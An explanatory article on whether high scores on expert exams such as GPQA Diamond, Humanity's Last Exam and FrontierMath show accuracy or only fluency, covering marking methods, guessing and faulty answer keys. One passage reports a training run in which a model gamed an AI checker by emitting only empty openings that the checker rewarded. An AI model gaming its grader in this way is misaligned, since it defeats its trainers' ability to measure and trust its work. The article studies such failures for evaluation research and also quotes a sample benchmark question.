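# Do high scores on expert-level exams show that language models are accurate, or only fluent?

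## What do these exams consist of, and what would passing by fluency mean?

Language models are AI systems that generate text, and developers compare them largely by their exam scores. An expert-level exam is a fixed set of questions that take graduate training or more to answer. One of the best known is GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. As of October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 96.3%, according to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of models.

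Strong models still make elementary mistakes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, noted in its May 2026 newsletter *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* that some models advise walking, not driving, to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that gives credit only for consistent success across a family of four related prompts. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved reading images, so the result is weaker evidence about knowledge of science than the scores might suggest.

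A language model's wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones, so some people suspect that high exam scores also reflect good writing more than knowledge. An article that the University of Sydney (2026) published in January states the sceptical view that in a language model the language is the intelligence and "there's nothing underneath".

### Accuracy and fluency

Accuracy is the share of answers whose content is correct, however they are worded. An answer is fluent if it is clear, confident, well organised and written in the language of the field, even if its content is wrong. Passing an exam by fluency would mean getting marks for wrong answers because they read well.

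Research on the brain gives one reason to distinguish fluency from accuracy. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities. For example, an English speaker knows that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" and not "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It also draws on things outside language, such as reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people.

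In humans, language and reasoning rely on different brain areas. Scans show a network in the frontal and temporal lobes that responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, work through logic or try to understand a computer program. People who have lost nearly all their language to severe aphasia, typically after a stroke, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect.

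People who speak well are usually thinking as they speak, so listeners learn to treat good sentences as a sign of thought. Mahowald and colleagues call this the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy, and people can easily commit it when judging language models. They illustrate it with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which continued the phrase "The meaning of life is" with grammatical sentences that made little sense.

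Fluency and accuracy do not correspond exactly to formal and functional competence. Fluency is broader than formal competence because it includes a specialist's tone and vocabulary, which make a wrong answer about quantum mechanics sound expert. Accuracy on an exam is a small part of functional competence. But the distinction does show that good writing is weak evidence of knowledge. How much a particular model knows is a separate question, and the answer changes quickly. In April 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged the functional competence of models to be patchy. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released the next month, scores about 50% in *GPQA Diamond*, a table of results from Vals AI, another testing firm, so the 2024 judgment describes much weaker models than those of 2026.

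A later paper, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), examines whether the two competences are separate inside models, as they are in brains. The answer matters little for interpreting exam scores, because a model can be better at one competence than the other even if both rely on the same mechanisms.

### How three exams work

Specialists wrote the 448 four-option questions in GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) and tried to make them hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields, with free use of the web and more than 30 minutes per question on average, got 34% right, against 25% for blind guessing. Diamond is the hardest subset of GPQA. According to Vals AI, a question qualified for it if the expert validators (specialists who checked the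 question by trying to answer it) answered correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did.

One sample question describes two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The test-taker must pick which energy difference would allow an observer to tell them apart, and the options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. The uncertainty principle makes the energy of the shorter-lived state uncertain by roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by its lifetime, about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only the largest option exceeds that. Vals AI prompts the model to reason step by step and then give its chosen letter in a fixed phrase. A short script finds the phrase and compares the letter with the answer key.

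*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions, and the model in eleventh place was only four or five questions behind. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, which means it got about seven questions wrong. An exam is called saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its composite index on 4 September.

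Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, is an attempt to create an exam that models have not yet saturated. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised it, and Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, wrote questions and competed for a prize pool of $500,000. Each question was first tested on the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question went to human reviewers only if every model got it wrong. One model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Two rounds of human review reduced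 these to 2,500 public questions plus a private set, which the organisers use to detect models overfitted to the public ones.

Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, and the other questions cover subjects from chemistry to classics. For one question, the model must give the number of paired tendons supported by a small paired bone found only in hummingbirds. About 14% of the questions include an image. Only 24% are multiple choice, with five or more options each; the others require an exact short answer. Each response includes an explanation, a final answer and the model's confidence as a percentage. A language model used only to check whether the final answer matches the key (an equality checker) then marks it right or wrong.

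The questions were chosen because models failed them, so the first scores were low. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8.0%. Guessing blindly on the multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam, would score up to about 5%, so these early results were hardly distinguishable from noise. Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small changes near zero. Later models have scored much higher. GPT-5 reached 25.3%, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reported 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. By October, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 61.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 59.1%.

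HLE scores from different sources may not be comparable. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* points out that many leaderboards leave out models that use tools, and that people often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only part. The two Claude scores are also labelled "default fallback", which means that Anthropic's safety system can pass questions it flags to another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks across its index, mostly on scientific questions.

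FrontierMath leaves the least room for prose. Expert mathematicians write and vet its problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the set has had 338 problems since a June 2026 revision that dealt with errors in many of them, with 295 in the main tiers and 43 in a harder fourth tier. Epoch AI has published only twelve and keeps the rest private, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it.

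A model taking FrontierMath can reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). It then submits a Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. The prompt forbids comments in the code. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns nothing. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in autumn 2026 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability, which is a scale score, not a percentage of problems solved.

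### What human experts score

Reports of GPQA results usually give a human score beside the model's, either about 65% or about 81%. The two human scores are for different sets of questions.

The 65% is expert accuracy on GPQA as a whole, where experts are people who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the question's field. It rises to 74% after discounting mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect. Artificial Analysis attributes the 65%, along with the 34% for non-experts, to Diamond. That cannot be right, because if no more than one of three non-experts answered each Diamond question correctly, their accuracy on Diamond is at most 33.3%.

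R&D World reports that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 compares models with an expert baseline of 81.2% on GPQA, and that models reached 93% in 2025. The baseline is for the Diamond set, since the 93% matches Diamond scores from that year. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a UK government library of code for testing models, lists 92.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in December.

However, 81% probably overstates the experts' accuracy, since their own answers helped decide which questions went into Diamond. Suppose that two experts each have a 65% chance of correctly answering any question in a large pool, and that all the questions are equally hard. Both will be right on about 42% of them (0.65 × 0.65). If the organisers keep exactly those questions, the two experts score 100% on the new set, while a third expert of the same ability would still score 65%. Real questions vary in difficulty, and the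 selection favours the ones that experts can do, so a new expert should do better on Diamond than on the whole of GPQA, but not as well as the validators. (The validators would have scored 100% if the rule had been strict, so an average of 81% implies that some questions were included although a validator had missed them.) The same filter lowers the non-experts' score, because their wrong answers were a condition for including a question, and so it exaggerates the gap between them and the experts.

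A fair comparison needs experts who had no part in selecting the questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes recruiting people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, to compare them with its o1 model. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* quotes a news report that puts their score at just under 70%. Inspect Evals gives 69.7% and credits it to the original GPQA paper, but the number is probably OpenAI's. It is above 65% and well below 81%, as the argument about selection would predict.

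The choice of human baseline mattered at the time because o1's single-attempt score of 77.3% was above the fresh experts' score but below the validators'. OpenAI concluded only that the model was better at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". A model that scores 96% is above every available human score.

HLE has no comparable baseline, because nobody is an expert in a hundred subjects. Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own domains. That figure is hard to reconcile with the exam's own audit, in which experts disagreed with about 15% of the answers.

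### Where a high score can come from

Several things could produce a score near the top of an exam, alone or in combination:

- The model knows the material and reasons its way to the correct answer.
- The prose pleases the marker, who gives credit for a wrong answer because it is clear and assured.
- The model guesses, and some of the guesses are right.
- The questions or their answers were in the model's training data, which is known as contamination, and the model repeats what it memorised.
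- The model finds a shortcut solution: it gets to the correct final answer by guessing, search or recall in place of the reasoning that the question was meant to test.
- The marking is faulty, because the key is wrong or because a lenient marker accepts an answer that does not match it.

Blind guessing accounts for very little of a 96.3% score on GPQA Diamond. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. For that to equal 96.3%, *k* must be about 95%, so luck adds little more than one percentage point. Guessing could add more if the model first ruled out some options, but ruling them out takes some knowledge.

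Only one item on the list is fluency. A model that had memorised the whole answer key would be perfectly accurate on the exam, however badly it wrote, but its score would not show whether it understood physics. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. An exam can measure accuracy perfectly and still have little construct validity as a test of scientific reasoning.

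Fluent prose can raise a score only if the marker sees it, so whether fluency could explain a high score depends on who or what does the marking. Writing out its working may well change a model's final answer, but any resulting gain in score is a gain in accuracy. In a key-marked exam, only the final answer counts. The script that marks GPQA Diamond for Vals AI looks for a letter, and the sample prompt in Inspect Evals requires the model to reply with nothing else. The program that marks FrontierMath receives a function without comments. HLE leaves more room for prose to affect the score, because its equality checker receives the entire response, including the explanation, with instructions to judge only whether the final answer matches the key. In an open-ended exam, a person or an AI grader (a language model that marks responses) reads and marks everything the model wrote, so a well-written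 wrong answer has a real chance of earning marks.

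## Can good writing raise a score when answers are marked against a key?

Good writing can hardly raise a score on an exam marked against a key. Question format matters more, because multiple-choice options help models in ways unrelated to how well they write.

### From a written response to a mark

*The Metanym Game* (2026) tested twelve models on GPQA Diamond in June 2026. Each prompt contained an instruction, the question and four options in shuffled order. The last line of the reply had to be "Answer:" followed by a letter from A to D. A model could write pages of reasoning before that line, but only the letter was marked, so a well-written argument for a wrong answer received no credit.

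Models do not always follow the format, so many scripts have fallback rules. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) ran 37 models on HLE's 513 text-only multiple-choice questions and used a script to extract the answer letters. The script looked first for an explicit label such as "Final Answer", then for a phrase such as "the correct answer is A", and if it found neither, it took the last letter that stood alone in the response. This last rule can award a point by accident, but a polished response is no more likely to benefit than a clumsy one. The script found no letter in 8.2% of responses, mostly because the response was empty or the model had failed to run.

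The form of a response can therefore affect its mark, but mainly by lowering it. *D-COT* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 43% on GPQA Diamond, and that the scoring script could not extract a valid answer from 31% of its responses. Of the responses with a readable letter, 62% were right. After the researchers trained the model to reason in a shorter, more disciplined way, the share of unreadable responses fell below 5% and the score rose to about 53%. But if every unreadable response gets the 25% credit that a blind guess would earn, the improvement shrinks from ten points to three or four, so most of the gain came from finishing with a readable letter.

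Larger models have the same problem when a tester limits the length of their responses. On the first pass of *The Metanym Game*, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a readable letter on only 95 of the 198 questions. The testers raised the limit and repeated the other 103 questions. Of the new responses, 90 were readable and 78 of those were right, while the 13 that were still unreadable counted as wrong. The second attempt raised the score from 41% to the published 80.8%. Vals AI measured 95.45% for the preview version of the same model. *The Metanym Game* also ran the models without a dedicated reasoning channel, which may explain much of the remaining gap.

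A strict script can also distort comparisons between languages. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested ten models on MMMLU, a multilingual version of the general-knowledge exam MMLU. Their combined accuracy was 52.3% when a script looked for the exact answer letter and 65.8% when an AI marked the same responses. The accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions was 19.8 percentage points with the script and 3.8 with the AI. We can't tell from these totals whether the script missed correct answers or the AI accepted wrong ones.

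### What an equality checker receives

A script cannot reliably mark HLE's short-answer questions, because the same answer can take many forms. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), an earlier version of the paper that describes the exam, the organisers give the question, the key and the whole response to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They instruct it to copy out the final answer, or write "None" if there isn't one, then explain whether the copied answer matches the key and finish with yes or no. It must not solve the problem or argue for a different answer. It may accept a numerical answer within "a small margin of error", which leaves some room for judgment. Scale AI's leaderboard uses the same checker.

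The checker has to be able to recognize a correct answer written in a different form from the key. For one question, the key was cos(π/n) / [2(1 + cos(π/n))], and the model's answer was cot(π/n) / [2 cot(π/2n)]. The checker used a half-angle identity to show that the two expressions are equal and marked the answer correct. A script that compared the characters would have marked it wrong.

Equality checkers now matter more than letter-matching scripts for comparing the strongest models. The index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now includes HLE-Diamond instead of GPQA Diamond. An equality checker marks HLE-Diamond's 1,000 open-answer questions.

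Checkers make few mistakes on ordinary responses. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a DeepSeek model checked short answers to HLE questions. One researcher marked 127 answers by hand, set aside three as too ambiguous, and agreed with the checker on 120 of the other 124. The researchers also made up 200 answers, half equivalent to the key and half not, and the checker labelled 195 correctly.

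*KCSAT-ML* (2026) reports a much larger test, using questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. It compared GPT-5's verdicts with those of fixed rules on 70,431 responses to questions with whole-number answers, and the two agreed on 99.31%. GPT-5 passed 351 responses that the rules failed, and failed 132 that the rules passed. The paper concludes that GPT-5 has no systematic tendency to accept or reject, although its lenient disagreements outnumber its strict ones by almost three to one. The net effect is to raise the score by only 0.3 percentage points. However, the rules could find an answer in only 74% of the responses to these questions, so the comparison leaves out the messy responses for which a model is most useful as a checker.

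In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro re-marked answers to a graduate economics exam that xAI's Grok 4.3 had marked. Gemini rejected 6 of the 1,491 answers that Grok had passed. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with human markers or fixed rules, because two AI checkers may make the same mistakes.

The key makes a large difference to how well an AI marks. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, used the model DeepSeek-V3 to mark answers to hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics. They measured its agreement with a rule-based marker by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 with the key and 0.72 without it. On GPQA Diamond and another exam, more than 80% of the errors that strong models made without a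 key were acceptances of wrong answers. (Graders that judge whole essays, often without any key, are a separate problem.)

No checker in these tests marked the same wrong answer in both polished and clumsy prose, so the tests do not isolate the effect of style, but they do suggest a limit on it. In the HLE test, the checker and the human disagreed on about 3% of answers. Even if every disagreement were a wrong answer that passed because it read well, good writing would have raised the score by only about three points.

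### Responses that contain no answer

Checkers can do much worse when a response contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run failed. They were rewarding a model whenever a checker, Qwen2.5-72B, judged that the model's response matched the key. The model stopped solving the problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the checker kept accepting.

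The researchers then gave a range of checkers ten responses of this kind, including a blank space and a colon. The questions came from five sets, three of them in mathematics, from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad problems. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 81% of these empty responses, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and o1 6%. But GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as the correct answer to 54% of the arithmetic questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space for 58% of the MATH problems.

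Fluency may explain why a marker accepted an opening that only promises reasoning, but not why it often accepted a blank space too. Perhaps a marker that has the question partly solves it, finds that the key is right, and approves the key instead of the response. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the key, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero on arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on MATH. Removing the question helped much less on a set of general reasoning questions, where the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

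Retraining almost eliminated the fault. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentences of 20,000 model responses, labelled them all as wrong, and added them to 160,000 existing training examples. Two Qwen models trained on this mixture accepted the empty responses 0.1% and 0.8% of the time on average, and neither accepted any one response more than 5.4% of the time on any set. The smaller model agreed with human markers as closely as GPT-4o did. Having the checker reason first and then taking a majority vote did not reliably fix the fault. It raised Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on arithmetic from 88% to 96%.

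These failures probably add little to HLE scores. A model taking the exam usually gives an answer, and the HLE prompt requires the checker to copy out that answer before judging it. But the experiment did not include o3-mini as a checker, so its error rate on empty responses is unknown. The risk is greater when a model is trained on a checker's verdicts, as the failed training run shows. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a checker would accept a vague answer or several answers at once.

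### How much guessing can add

Blind guessing on 198 four-option questions gives 49.5 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(198 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6. A score of 96.3% is about 191 correct answers, which is 23 standard deviations above that average.

If a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses the rest, the earlier formula can be rearranged to *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75, where *s* is the score. On GPQA Diamond, a score of 96.3% corresponds to about 188 questions answered without guessing and ten guessed, of which two or three turn out right. Guessing matters far more at lower scores. For GPT-4's score of 39%, the formula gives a *k* of only about 19%, which means that guessing supplied more than half of its correct answers.

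The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options. It leaves out misconceptions, which are worse than guessing because a model that firmly believes something false will pick the wrong option every time. If all seven of GPT-6 Astra's errors were misconceptions, it would know 96.3% of the answers, and none of its correct answers would be lucky guesses.

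Eliminating options has the opposite effect. A model may be able to reject an option without understanding the science, for example because it is the odd one out. If *c* is the chance of getting a question right without knowing the answer, the formula becomes *k* = (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). If the model can always rule out two options, *c* is 50% and a score of 96.3% implies that it knows 92.6% of the answers. With *c* at 80%, it would still have to know about 81%. It could know less than half of the answers only if it could get nearly every question right from the options alone.

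### What the options give away

Chandak and colleagues measured how well a model can pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this, then tested it on items that were not in its training data.

| Exam | Blind guessing | Options without the question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
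| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

Options written by AI seem to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro took questions from MMLU and used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the number of options from four to ten. The model trained on options alone did slightly better on the new exam than on the old one, even though the extra options should have made guessing harder.

These results show that the options contain clues, but not that a model uses them when it also has the question. Qwen3-4B got 41% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone after training, but 23% without it. GPQA took explicit measures against such clues. Even if GPQA Diamond had as many clues as MMLU-Pro, so that *c* was 41%, a model that scored 96.3% would still have to know roughly 94% of the answers.

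Options can also help by showing a model that it has made a mistake. Chandak and colleagues observed that models usually try to solve a multiple-choice question as if it had no options. If their result is not listed, they try again or test each option in turn. A chemist who calculates a yield of 40% but sees only 20%, 60%, 70% and 80% listed would do the same. This takes knowledge, but less than producing the right answer without options.

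To measure the whole effect, Chandak and colleagues removed the options and had an equality checker mark the free answers. Many questions make no sense without their options ("Which of the following..."), so human annotators first selected questions that were specific enough to answer without them and had a single correct answer, which left 126 from GPQA Diamond. Accuracy fell by more than 20% across the models tested, and the best model scored 60%.

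Blind guessing explains only part of that fall. With four options, a model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 70%, so guessing would add ten points. The rest of the fall presumably comes from losing the clues in the options and the chance to notice mistakes. Some of the smaller commercial chat models also moved up the ranking, while Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 dropped sharply. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't infer from the result how far a model that scores 96% today would fall.

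Chandak and colleagues also tested a format in which the model sees one option at a time and must accept the right one and reject all the others. They argue that adding "none of the above" to a question has much the same effect, because the model can no longer just pick the most plausible option listed. On MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% in the one-at-a-time format and 52% with free answers. But the two formats often gave different results for the same problem, and agreement between the one-at-a-time results and rule-based marking of the free answers was only 0.43 on Scott's π. Agreement was even lower for ordinary multiple choice, at 0.26, and 85% of that format's errors gave credit for problems the model could not solve without seeing the options.

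Newer models still do better when given answer options, at least on questions about the news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared the two formats and found an average gap of 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for the much weaker GPT-4o mini. News questions depend on finding recent information, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a science exam. Still, the smaller gap for Gemini 3 Pro suggests that stronger models rely less on the options.

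*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports higher accuracy on HLE's multiple-choice questions than on its short-answer ones. One reason is that models can guess. The paper describes five or more options per question, but Sharma and colleagues found between 2 and 21, so a guess is much more likely to be correct on some questions than on others. Another reason is that the screening was looser for multiple-choice questions, to allow for one lucky guess.

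Current HLE scores are too high to come from multiple-choice questions alone. Those questions make up only 24% of the exam, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4%. Even if it got every one of them right, it must also have answered about half of the short-answer questions correctly, with no options to choose from.

Changing the questions in GPQA Diamond has made little difference to scores. *VeRA* (2026) produced 871 variants of the 198 questions, and 16 models averaged 79.4% on the variants and 79.3% on the originals. This is some evidence against simple memorisation, but AI models validated the new answers, and the variants were still multiple-choice.

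### Prompts, providers and companies' own figures

The same model can score differently on the same exam depending on how the tester runs it. Epoch AI compared four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond and found that each used its own prompt and that they differed in temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single set-up varied by about as much. The exam has only 198 questions, so a score near 77% has a standard error of about three points.

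The company that hosts an open model can affect its score more than the prompt does. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting services, and some services returned empty responses, cut responses off early or refused requests because of limits on traffic. Epoch counted a failure as a wrong answer if it persisted after three retries. One service ignored the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Faults like these mostly make scores understate a model's ability.

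An exam score may also overstate the accuracy people get from a chatbot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on identical questions, through both the ordinary chat page and the programming interface (API) that testers normally use. The systems answered questions from nine benchmarks, five times each. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, with gaps of 1.9 to 4.6 points for individual systems.

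Changing the temperature or a related sampling setting had no significant effect on accuracy in the four models that Wang and colleagues tested, so those settings are unlikely to explain the gap between the API and the chat page. Adding the chatbots' published system prompts (the company's standing instructions to its model) did not close the gap either. The companies do not disclose which version of a model runs on the chat page, so part of the gap may come from comparing different versions. On MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, their ranking through the API was almost unrelated to their ranking on the chat page (a correlation of 0.11).

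A company could choose, from the many possible settings, the ones that give its model the highest score. It could also ask each question many times and submit the most common answer. Epoch AI looked for signs of this by comparing published GPQA Diamond scores with its own measurements for eight models, each from a different developer.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
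|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The published score is higher for six of the eight models, but the average difference is 0.7 points. (Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that the company endorsed.) The check would miss a small exaggeration, because a single score would have to be four to six points too high to stand out. It also covers no model newer than GPT-5. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI ran the tests on which GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored above 95%, so those scores do not rely on the companies'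 own reports.

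## What do wrong answer keys reveal about the models?

Independent testing cannot correct a mistake in the exam itself. Scores measure agreement with the answer key, so a model loses a point for a right answer wherever the key is wrong. Recent audits found many such errors in HLE and FrontierMath. These errors make scores harder to interpret, but they also provide a test of accuracy. If models agree with the corrected keys much more often than with the faulty ones, their answers were following the facts of the subject rather than the exam's key.

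### How many keys are wrong

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered the 321 text-only questions in those subjects. FutureHouse checked the answers using its own AI agent, which searches and reads scientific papers, and some independent specialists. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on the interpretation of the question or the evidence. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more exact figure of 29% for the contradicted answers, and adds that HLE's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

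The HLE organisers replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which reports an expert disagreement rate of about 18% from a peer review of biology, chemistry and health questions. The rate rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. The organisers argue that a lone reviewer can easily miss a decades-old paper that settles a question. They also point out that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option listed.

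The point about lone reviewers is a good reason to prefer 18% over 25%. The point about unpublished experiments is less reassuring, because an answer that only its author can confirm may be true, but other people have little reason to trust the key if published research contradicts it.

The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for HLE as a whole. They recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. Auditors, authors and organisers then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The organisers removed or revised questions with similar faults across the exam, and repeated the audit on another 200 questions.

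FrontierMath had even more errors, although expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the problems (147 of 350). Epoch AI corrected 135 of these and removed the other 12. It removed 5 of the 300 problems in the main tiers and 7 of the 50 in the hardest tier, so problems in the hardest tier seem to have been more difficult to repair.

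### Why hard exams collect wrong keys

Every model can fail a question because it is difficult or because its answer key is wrong. HLE's filter kept the short-answer questions that every model failed, so it let both kinds through. Ríos attributes the high error rate to this filter.

The filter concentrates wrong keys more as the models improve. Suppose that a share *w* of the submitted questions have wrong keys, and that the models fail a share *f* of the questions with correct keys. If the models never match a wrong key, the share of wrong keys among the questions that pass the filter is *w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)*f*). When *w* is 3%, this share is about 6% if the models fail half of the questions with correct keys, and 38% if they fail one in twenty.

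If 3% of the roughly 70,000 attempts at writing HLE questions had wrong keys, that would be 2,100 questions. This equals 16% of the 13,000 that passed the filter, close to the organisers' final estimate of 15.4%. The 3% is only an assumption, and contributors may have tried several versions of the same question. Still, the finished exam could contain many errors even if contributors were not careless.

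Human review could have removed the errors, but many questions were so specialised that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full. Reviewers concentrated on whether a question followed the guidelines. The organisers later invited the public to report errors, and checked each report with the question's author when appropriate.

The filter can raise the share of wrong answer keys only if the models answer many sound questions correctly. If they failed every question, the error rate would stay at 3%. A high error rate is therefore evidence that the models could answer some questions correctly, but it is weak evidence because nobody measured the error rate among the original submissions.

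GPQA Diamond, by contrast, kept only questions whose keyed answer expert validators had reached themselves, which would remove most questions with a wrong key. It also required that most non-experts fail, which slightly favours wrong keys, but those questions still had to pass the expert check.

### Do models match the corrected answers?

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 public HLE questions and measured how correcting errors changed models' scores. The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen3-Max, one of the models they tested.

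Outside specialists judged the wording of each question, its answer and the author's worked solution. Several AI models also made eight attempts at each question. Reviewers at Alibaba weighed this evidence and accepted 668 questions without changes. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to faulty questions that looked fixable, and the reviewers chose between the corrections or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The researchers classed the remaining 689 as uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or because nobody on the project had the necessary expertise.

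Many revisions changed only the worked solution, which is not used in marking, so these totals do not mean that only 668 questions had correct keys.

One wrong key concerned speculative decoding, a way of making a language model faster. A draft model proposes the next token, and a target model accepts it with probability min(1, *P*_target / *P*_draft), where *P* is the probability each model assigns to that token. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate if the same model does both jobs. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The original key was "less than 1", so a model that answered correctly lost the point. The question's author had attributed to the algorithm small numerical differences that arise when it runs on real hardware.

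Zhai and colleagues tested the models on the text-only questions, five times each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the corrections. The "revised" columns cover only questions whose wording or key changed.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Revised, before | Revised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
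| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
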